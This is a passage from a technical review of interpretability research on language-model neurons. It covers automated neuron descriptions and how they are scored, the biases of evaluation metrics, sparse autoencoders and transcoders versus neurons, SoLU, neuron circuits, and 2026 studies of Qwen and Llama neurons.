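1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons.
2. The simulator scored them, and the researchers kept the best one for each pole.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that best description directly from the top excerpts.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for every pole of every neuron, and the simulator picked the best.

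Without fine-tuning, the model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match the fine-tuned model's results with 50. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the finished descriptions, and it did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

One of the researchers also described 100 random neurons by hand, using the same excerpts as GPT-4 and revising the descriptions after checking the simulator's score if needed. On excerpts that neither had used, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

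However, the person made about three attempts per neuron and the model made 25, so part of the difference may come from having more attempts to choose from. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions much like the model's, and may have learned to rely on wording that people wouldn't understand. Choi and colleagues checked this with a larger Llama model that they hadn't trained for the task. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 against 0.34, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on the trained simulator.

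That check also shows that an absolute score means little by itself. Changing the simulator lowered the score of the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, so most of the difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 reported by Bills and colleagues could come from the scoring method. The two projects also used different models and text, and Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top excerpts and only five random ones.

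In this model, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the steady decline with depth seen in GPT-2 XL doesn't hold for every model. Choi and colleagues also found that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations too weak to appear among the top excerpts. For instance, some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on text unrelated to it.

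### Agents that run experiments

All of these descriptions come from a fixed set of excerpts. A researcher would normally form a guess and then test it on new inputs. MAIA (Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) does this for image networks. It is an agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can edit out the grass and check whether the unit still fires.

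One evaluation used artificial neurons whose correct descriptions the researchers knew. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, the earlier method trained on people's descriptions, and slightly preferred them to those people wrote with the same tools. In another experiment, researchers used MAIA to look for neurons that recognise a breed of dog whatever the background. A classifier that used only the selected neurons did better on test images than one that used all the neurons.

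But on ordinary image classifiers, MAIA did no better than simpler methods in a comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, and it is much more expensive per neuron. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for lists of thousands of features and suggests using it after another method has reduced the list to a handful. The company Goodfire nevertheless used agents to describe a language model's neurons in 2026.

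### Several descriptions for one neuron

An agent can still give a single description to a neuron that has several roles. PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), always produces five descriptions per neuron. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations, uses a second model to sort them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the neuron most strongly.

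OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences, and words such as "a" and "an".

To test a description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it and ran the network on these and on 1,000 other texts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the first group activates the neuron more than one from the second, so a useless description gets about 0.5. They tested 60 neurons in each model. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

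| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, but reassigned to random neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The single descriptions by Bills and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.64. PRISM's 0.85 counts only the best of five descriptions, and the best of five wrong descriptions already reaches 0.65 (bottom row). Comparing averages is fairer, and PRISM's average is no better than the earlier method's. If a neuron really has five roles, all five descriptions should do well.

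In Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM's best description scored 0.71, but the average score was only 0.52. The average may be low partly because the test uses a neuron's mean activation over a text of up to 512 tokens. A neuron that fires on one word would hardly change that mean, and in Llama, positive and negative activations can cancel out.

NeuronScope, a 2026 method, splits a broad description into separate conditions and rewrites each one. It doesn't fix the number of descriptions in advance. It scores 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the same method without the rewriting, but that gain isn't measured against the Transluce descriptions. The rewriting runs for up to five rounds of eight candidates each and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so some improvement is likely even if the later candidates are no better on average than the first.

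Liu and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to count a neuron's roles. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Rolla and Corvallis, often with a university nearby. NeuronScope's three descriptions are the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of any towns in the world. The third includes the other two, so they aren't three unrelated roles. The first draft described another neuron as responding to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but the final list has six descriptions of programming code and none that mention calculation.

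### Which tests reward bad descriptions

The studies so far used different tests, and each test favours certain mistakes. The most common tests for language models are these:

| Test | Task for the language model |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Guess the activation on every token |
| Detection | Say whether an excerpt activates the neuron |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt activate the neuron |
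| Writing new inputs | Write texts that fit the description, to run through the network |

Detection and fuzzing, as *Automating interpretability with agents* defines them, need only yes-or-no answers. But EleutherAI, a research group, warns that such tests, like simulation, mainly check whether the description covers the active examples, because randomly chosen counterexamples rarely show that it covers too much. Writing new inputs avoids this problem, but the writer may produce only some of the inputs a description covers. For a feature described by the word "stop", the writer might always produce "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

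*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of turning such tests into a score. It starts with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. Out of six pictures, the neuron fires on two of dogs and one of a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of active pictures covered | Share of covered pictures that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
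| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first measure, recall, gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and the second, precision, gives "cat" the same score as "pet". Only IoU, the measure from Network Dissection, scores the correct description, "pet", higher than any other.

The researchers turned this into two tests that any good measure should pass. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test removes half of the inputs from the list at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The researchers measured the share of neurons in image and language models for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale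 from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation over top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC as PRISM uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Correlation, F1 and IoU passed, as did two measures not shown here. Recall never fell when the description became too broad. Researchers are measuring recall when they ask people whether a description fits the top examples.

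Top-and-random correlation, the usual score for descriptions of language model neurons, often failed to detect descriptions that were too broad. As in the "2001" example, a small random sample rarely contains the extra inputs that a broad description covers. Choi and colleagues included random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, but five excerpts are too few to do this well. Their scores are still useful for choosing between "word fragments such as 'ab'" and "technical words", but not for telling whether a neuron responds to "ab" in general or only at the start of a word.

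Tests that use newly written inputs have the opposite bias. If a neuron fires on all dogs, texts about poodles activate it as strongly as texts about dogs in general, so "poodles" scores as high as "dogs". PRISM uses such a test, so its scores can't show whether five descriptions cover five separate roles or five parts of one role. Variants of the last measure in the table have the same bias. MAIA's evaluation used one, and so did SASC, an early method for describing components of language models.

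Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They used each measure to score every pairing of a neuron with a description, then rated how highly it ranked the correct pairs, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation over all inputs did best at 0.88, while top-and-random correlation scored only 0.66.

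Correlation over all inputs is harder to measure, because if a neuron fires on only one excerpt in 10,000, a random sample must be very large to include enough of those excerpts. For language models, a simulator could be used to estimate this correlation with the weighted sampling from *Beyond Top Activations*, using inputs from the whole range of activations instead of mostly the top.

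## A one-layer transformer's 512 neurons against learned features

Most of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly, perhaps because no short description fits a typical neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is the wrong thing to describe. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They replaced the 512 neurons with 4,096 learned features and described those.

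### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Each item, or learned feature, is a direction in the space of the neurons' activations, which means a fixed mixture of neurons. If x holds the layer's activations on one token, the encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder uses the features to rebuild x:

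f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the features' directions, and bₑ and b_d are constants. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many tokens (8 billion here). The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the real ones. The second charges for total feature activity, so training favours rebuilding x from few features. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the feature activations and double the directions, which would cut the penalty without changing x̂.

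Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the list has three features with the directions (1, 0) for code, (0, 1) for Korean and (0.6, 0.8) for Arabic. With b_d = 0, this encoder would work:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 6)

| Text | Neurons | Code, Korean, Arabic | Rebuilt neurons | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Korean | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
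| Arabic | (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| Something else | (3, 3) | 0, 0, 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 |

Each neuron responds to two of the three languages, but each feature responds to only one. The Arabic activations also equal 3 × code + 4 × Korean, but the sparsity penalty would then be 7λ instead of 5λ. In the last row, no feature fits the activations well, so the autoencoder loses part of them.

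This training does not reveal what a feature means, and a feature's 512 numbers in W_d are no easier to read than a neuron's weights. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran text through the model and looked at what activated each feature, as other researchers had done with neurons.

### A feature for Arabic script

One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The Arabic share of those tokens rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

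No neuron does the same job as the Arabic feature. The researchers looked at the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons and found only one passage in Arabic script. The neuron whose activation best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activity. Someone describing this model neuron by neuron would probably never learn that it handles Arabic separately.

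The researchers also trained a second transformer, with its own autoencoder, from different random weights. One of that autoencoder's features had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### The blinded rating

The Arabic feature was a favourable example, because a program can easily recognise the script. To judge more typical cases, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Top examples can make a mixed neuron look simple, so the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal bands and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 bands on this scale:

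| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in an interpretation? | 0–3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| Do the words the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those words don't fit, are their effects clearly separate in size? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the third question leave nothing to score on the fourth. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form even a guess about it. The median band of a feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

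The language model Claude also wrote descriptions of the units and used them to judge which words each unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One rater's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. But the comparison favours features in one respect, since their training forces them to fire rarely. On random text, 88% of the features' activations were zero, compared with 54% of the neurons'. A unit that fires on almost half of all tokens is hard to sum up in a phrase, even if it has a single function. Jermyn may also have had a good idea of which units were neurons because of this difference.

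A control experiment showed that a feature can score well automatically because it is easy to describe, even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". At the median, Claude predicted activations better for the shuffled model's features than for the real model's, although human raters favoured the real model.

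Learned features also had an advantage over neurons in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, reports that for 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. A random sample of 100 features was also significantly more interpretable than a random sample of 100 neurons.

### Clearer neurons through a different activation function

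Before turning to autoencoders, Anthropic had tried to train models whose neurons were clear from the start. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest inputs. A neuron with a large input therefore suppresses the others, and a signal spread over several neurons shrinks. This should make the model more likely to learn a separate neuron for each feature.

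On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation, restored the performance. The table shows what the two steps do to a layer with four neurons.

| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
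| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU almost preserves the signal in a single neuron and shrinks the two signals that are spread across neurons. But LayerNorm then scales the weakest signal up to the strength of the one above it.

Raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron, not knowing which model it came from, and decided whether one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons that met this threshold from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

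Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU achieved this gain by making some features clear and hiding others. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where features spread over many neurons are too small to notice, but the later layers receive those features at full size. In an informal check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples, especially when training aims to make strong activations clear.

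Bricken and colleagues pushed the idea further by training models in which only one neuron fires at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons were still mixed. They explain this with four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. The loss, or prediction error, depends on when it fires:

| The neuron fires on | What the model can predict | Average loss |
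|---|---|---|
| A only | A exactly, otherwise a guess among three tokens | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | Always a guess between two tokens | ln 2 = 0.69 |

Training tends to produce neurons that respond to a mix of inputs because they give better predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture couldn't make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic, so they decomposed already trained models instead.

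### What goes wrong with learned features

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer it describes. When Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on activations rebuilt from 4,096 features, it kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The rest was lost to reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

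The features also depend on the length of the list. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode into ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. This is called feature splitting. It can reveal distinctions nobody was looking for, such as whether a string decodes into ordinary text, but it also means that "the base64 feature" partly reflects a researcher's choice of list length.

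In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs that fit the general one's description. Suppose one feature responds to words that begin with L and another to "lion". If their directions are perpendicular and both fire at strength 1 on "lion", the penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" direction points midway between the two, that feature alone can rebuild the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favors an L feature that fires on every L word except "lion". A reader who described that feature as "words beginning with L" would have no reason to expect the exception. The Arabic feature has a similar-looking gap. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

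### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, cite all three faults as reasons to try neurons again. In their 2026 paper, they ask whether a small set of neurons, which they call a circuit, can account for something a model does. They tested circuits on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

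Let m be the model's average score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured m again. They used two measures:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every unit averaged, and C̄ is everything except the circuit. Suppose m is 4.2 for the whole model and 0.2 with every unit averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the other units alone give 0.4, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it contributes.

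Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than learned features. They treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons, although the output projection combines all 14,336 of the layer's neurons into each coordinate. Arora and colleagues made two changes, one of which was to measure the activations before the projection. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other change was in how they chose the units. An attribution score estimates how much a unit contributes to m, and the circuit consists of the units with the highest scores. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, changes a unit's activation in steps from its value on a counterpart sentence ("The secretary near the cars") to its value on the original, and averages the gradient of m along the way. This took ten backward passes through the network and can be noisy in deep models. RelP, the replacement,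 needs one pass:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterpart) × gradient of m

RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that holds each nonlinear step at its value for the input sentence. For example, Swish(z) is z times a number that depends on z, and RelP treats that number as a constant. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two readings, as gated neurons do. If the readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Each reading times its gradient is also 6, so the two add up to 12, and halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

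With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of features learned from the MLP outputs were no smaller at the same quality, even though they could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit, which neuron circuits don't have. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

### Readable, or sufficient

Jermyn's ratings are compatible with the Llama circuits. Jermyn judged whether a person could say what a unit responds to across all kinds of text, in a tiny model with plain ReLU neurons. Arora and colleagues measured whether a set of units was enough for one behaviour in a model with 8 billion weights, on sentences built from four templates. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, web addresses and Korean can be essential to such a circuit. On those sentences it responds only to plural nouns, because the templates contain no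 web addresses or Korean.

The circuit's highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun was neuron 12056 in layer 19. The automatic description of its negative pole begins "direct references to objects or concepts", which doesn't suggest a grammatical role. Arora and colleagues recognised its role in this task by reading the top examples themselves, where they found plural English subjects such as "they".

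Their other main experiment comes closer to testing readability. They traced how Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted each group's role. Changing one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence for the descriptions of those 23 neurons, but not for those of the other 234. The researchers acknowledge that such circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

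Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked both questions about the same models. A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a long list of features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, treated the two poles of each neuron as separate units, and trained a small linear correction for the layer's output. The table gives their main results, mostly from Gemma 3 4B.

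| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | Better | Worse |
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Worse | Better |
| Clarity at the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Clarity across the whole range | Clearly worse | Better |
| Top example contains the two-word phrase sought | Close to 0% | 75.6% |

The neurons did well on sufficiency and the learned features did well on readability, as in the two earlier studies. The results also suggest that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

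Neurons and learned features also overlap. In the later layers, over half of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random weights, only about 22,000 features reappeared, and almost half of those matched single neurons. The layer has 20,480 neuron poles. Features that don't reappear when training is repeated are poor candidates for the model's real units, even if they are easy to describe.

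The overlap was much smaller in the one-layer case. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the 2023 experiment on a similar model, found that only 4% of the features could be explained well by a single neuron. Depth may partly explain the difference, because Shabalin and Piotrowski also found few matches in early layers. The low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet are harder to compare because those features came from the residual stream, which collects the output of many layers.

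Learned features can still separate roles that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fire, each of which also responds to unrelated inputs. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. On tokens where such a feature is active, the activations of a neuron it combines form a cluster separate from that neuron's unrelated activations.

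## Qwen's neurons in 2026: strong activations, few roles, and descriptions that predict

Much of the evidence against neurons as a unit of study came from small or old language models, such as GPT-2 XL and a one-layer transformer. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues at the company Goodfire, including Cammarata, argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons of a current model are clear enough to study directly. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router in each layer sends each token to a few of many separate sub-networks, called experts.

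Tigges and colleagues ran a test for each of three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong thing to study. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, and only groups of them might have a function. Each neuron might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too loose to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

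### Removing the weak activations

For each token, the researchers kept the strongest activations among the neurons of each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. When they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons per layer, removing 92.2%, the model's average loss rose by only 2.9%.

Removing the weakest 92% of activations can have little effect because weak activations add up slowly. Suppose 320 neurons have an activation of 1, the other 3,776 have an activation of 0.05, and their output vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Together the strong neurons then add a vector of length √320 = 17.9 to the residual stream, and the weak ones add one of length 0.05 × √3,776 = 3.1.

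An average loss also doesn't show how the damage is distributed across tokens. With a starting loss of 2.0, a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If that rise is spread evenly, the model gives the right next token about 94% of the probability it used to. But the average would rise by the same amount if nothing changed on 99% of tokens and the right token became 330 times less likely on the other 1%.

The part of the study on restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations suggests that the damage is uneven. These activations arise when both of a gated neuron's readings are negative. The Swish function never falls below about −0.28, so a double-negative activation is at most about 0.28 times the size of the second reading, while activations from two positive readings have no such limit. A cut-off based on strength therefore tends to remove double-negative activations, even though the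 OLMo neuron that promotes "again" was easiest to understand from them.

Tigges and colleagues also compared strong and weak activations of the same neuron. Neurons had most of their influence on later layers when their activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Out of a million tokens, 30,000 fall in each of these ranges, far more than the top examples cover. GPT-4, for instance, described each neuron in GPT-2 XL from 20 excerpts. The influence also seems more concentrated than in ResNet-50, where the top 10% of images accounted for only 31% of a neuron's effect, though the two studies measured influence differently.

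### Grouping firings by what caused them

For the second test, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a given context and which later neurons used its output. They call these connections a subcircuit. They then clustered each neuron's subcircuits into "modes", so that activations with similar causes and uses count as one role even if the texts cover different topics.

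Suppose a neuron fires at the end of four passages. The middle columns show how much of its activation comes from each of two earlier neurons, one that detects when a length of time is expected next and one that detects chess moves.

| Passage | From "time due" | From "chess moves" | Later neurons that use the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe: "Bake for" | 5.1 | 0.0 | Numbers |
| Court report: "was jailed for" | 4.8 | 0.1 | Numbers |
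| Timetable: "The bus waits for" | 4.5 | 0.2 | Numbers |
| Chess report: "The queen takes the" | 0.2 | 4.9 | Chess pieces |

These passages cover four topics but form only two modes when sorted by subcircuit. The contributions in any two of the first three rows have a cosine similarity above 0.99, while those in the first and last rows have a similarity of 0.04.

In Qwen, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had only a few modes that mattered. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

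Weighting modes by their effect makes a neuron look purer than counting its firings would. If 600 firings in one mode each change the loss by 0.05 and 400 firings in another each change it by 0.001, the first mode has 98.7% of the total effect. Weighting by effect is the right way to understand what the model relies on, but a person using the neuron to detect the first mode would be wrong on 40% of its firings.

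*DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic neurons into subunits, produces much higher counts. It divided three neurons of a Gemma 3 model with 270 million weights into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. One of these neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, but a single automatic description of the whole neuron had scored 0.93, which suggests that a neuron with 24 subunits doesn't have 24 unrelated roles. The number of subunits, like the number of modes or of features in a sparse autoencoder, depends on how finely the method divides.

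### What the descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues had research agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Another model, the judge, then had to use the description.

Given a description, the judge could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easiest of the tests, because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. For a neuron that fires only on dogs, the description "animals" would score almost as well as "dogs". The 95% figure also overstates how often the judge's picks would be right in ordinary use, where most passages don't make a given neuron fire. Suppose 1% of passages do, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, along with 495 that don't, so 16% of its picks would be right.

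Simulation is harder. The judge guessed the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron these guesses could repair. In terms of the model's loss L, a score of this kind is

recovered = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_ceiling)

where L_ceiling is the loss when as much of the damage as possible has been repaired. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0100, and the best possible repair brings it down to 2.0020. Guesses that bring it to about 2.0042 recover 73% of the restorable damage, but only 58% of all the damage.

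In Qwen, the guessed activations repaired 73% of the restorable damage. Unlike the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, this measure requires guesses of the right size, since doubling every guess would add a vector of the wrong length to the residual stream. But the result applies only to strong activations, which the researchers could also describe most precisely.

In the last test, a model wrote text from the description, and this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description would probably fail this test if it named something that merely accompanies the real cause, such as "grass" for a neuron that responds to dogs. However, like other tests that use newly written text, this one can pass a description that is too narrow, such as "poodles" for the same neuron. Text written to include as many triggers as possible may also be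 unlike anything people write, so a record activation doesn't show the full range of inputs the neuron responds to.

The first and last tests partly make up for each other's weaknesses. "Poodles" is too narrow a description of a dog neuron and would miss many of the passages that activate it, while "animals" is too broad and would often lead a writer to write about cats. A description that passes both tests is more likely to be about as broad as it should be, although near misses, such as passages about wolves, would test this more directly than random text does.

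### Six neurons behind "an"

Measuring the damage from removing one neuron has a drawback, because other neurons may be able to do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a later Goodfire study, looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together. The method has four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, multiply every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top next token. Keep the five neurons in each layer where the size of this product is largest.
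2. Link pairs of neurons that appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, called communities, of up to 128.
4. On new prompts, remove a community and see whether the prediction changes. Then keep the community, remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers, and see whether the prediction survives.

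One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without it, Llama completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Shilov and colleagues removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and then tested all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. The table gives the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the original ones (0 means no change).

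| Members of the community left in place | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but two, including the strongest | 0.65 |
| All but three, including the strongest | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The rows for two and three missing members show particular combinations, and other combinations did less damage. A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. So for some neurons, a single removal may leave very little damage for a simulation to repair. Other communities don't have this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

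At least one community passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified complete common phrases or make a particular word less likely, but some are for addition, multiplication and closing brackets. The 10.3% figure is low if one expects a few neurons to account for most of what the model does. The true figure could be higher, because the method covers only the last token of each prompt and each run of the clustering puts a neuron in one community even if it belongs in several.

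### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The most quoted number in this debate comes from Cammarata's October essay, which also rejects superposition as the explanation for mixed neurons in image networks. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model (one without experts), Cammarata estimated the following:

| Share of neuron poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
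| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata also reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of weights, and contrasts them with the automatic descriptions of GPT-2 XL, where the most generous measure counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The models, the tools, the definition of "interpretable" and almost everything else differ between the two figures, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much clearer neurons have become.

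The essay advises against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how closely related two things must be to count as one, such as similar idioms in two languages, and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. According to Cammarata, including weak activations usually adds related things rather than making the neuron illegible. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

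Suppose one neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens and another on 30%. A cut-off at the top 3% of activations includes all of the first neuron's firings, along with many tokens on which it doesn't fire, but only a tenth of the second neuron's firings. A cut-off at half of each neuron's maximum would select different tokens. Cammarata is wary of a standard rule for all neurons and would rather trust the range each neuron has learned.

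Some errors make neurons look more like arbitrary mixtures than they are. The audit's tool classified contexts using only the preceding text, so it assigned the Titanic neuron unrelated roles in places where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

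The emphasis on strong activations fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, in which neurons were as clear as learned features only at their strongest activations. Nobody has yet published an independent check of the 90% figure. A check would need raters with no stake in the result and a rule, set in advance, for the weakest activation that counts.

### More neurons per token in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and 17 of them were dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

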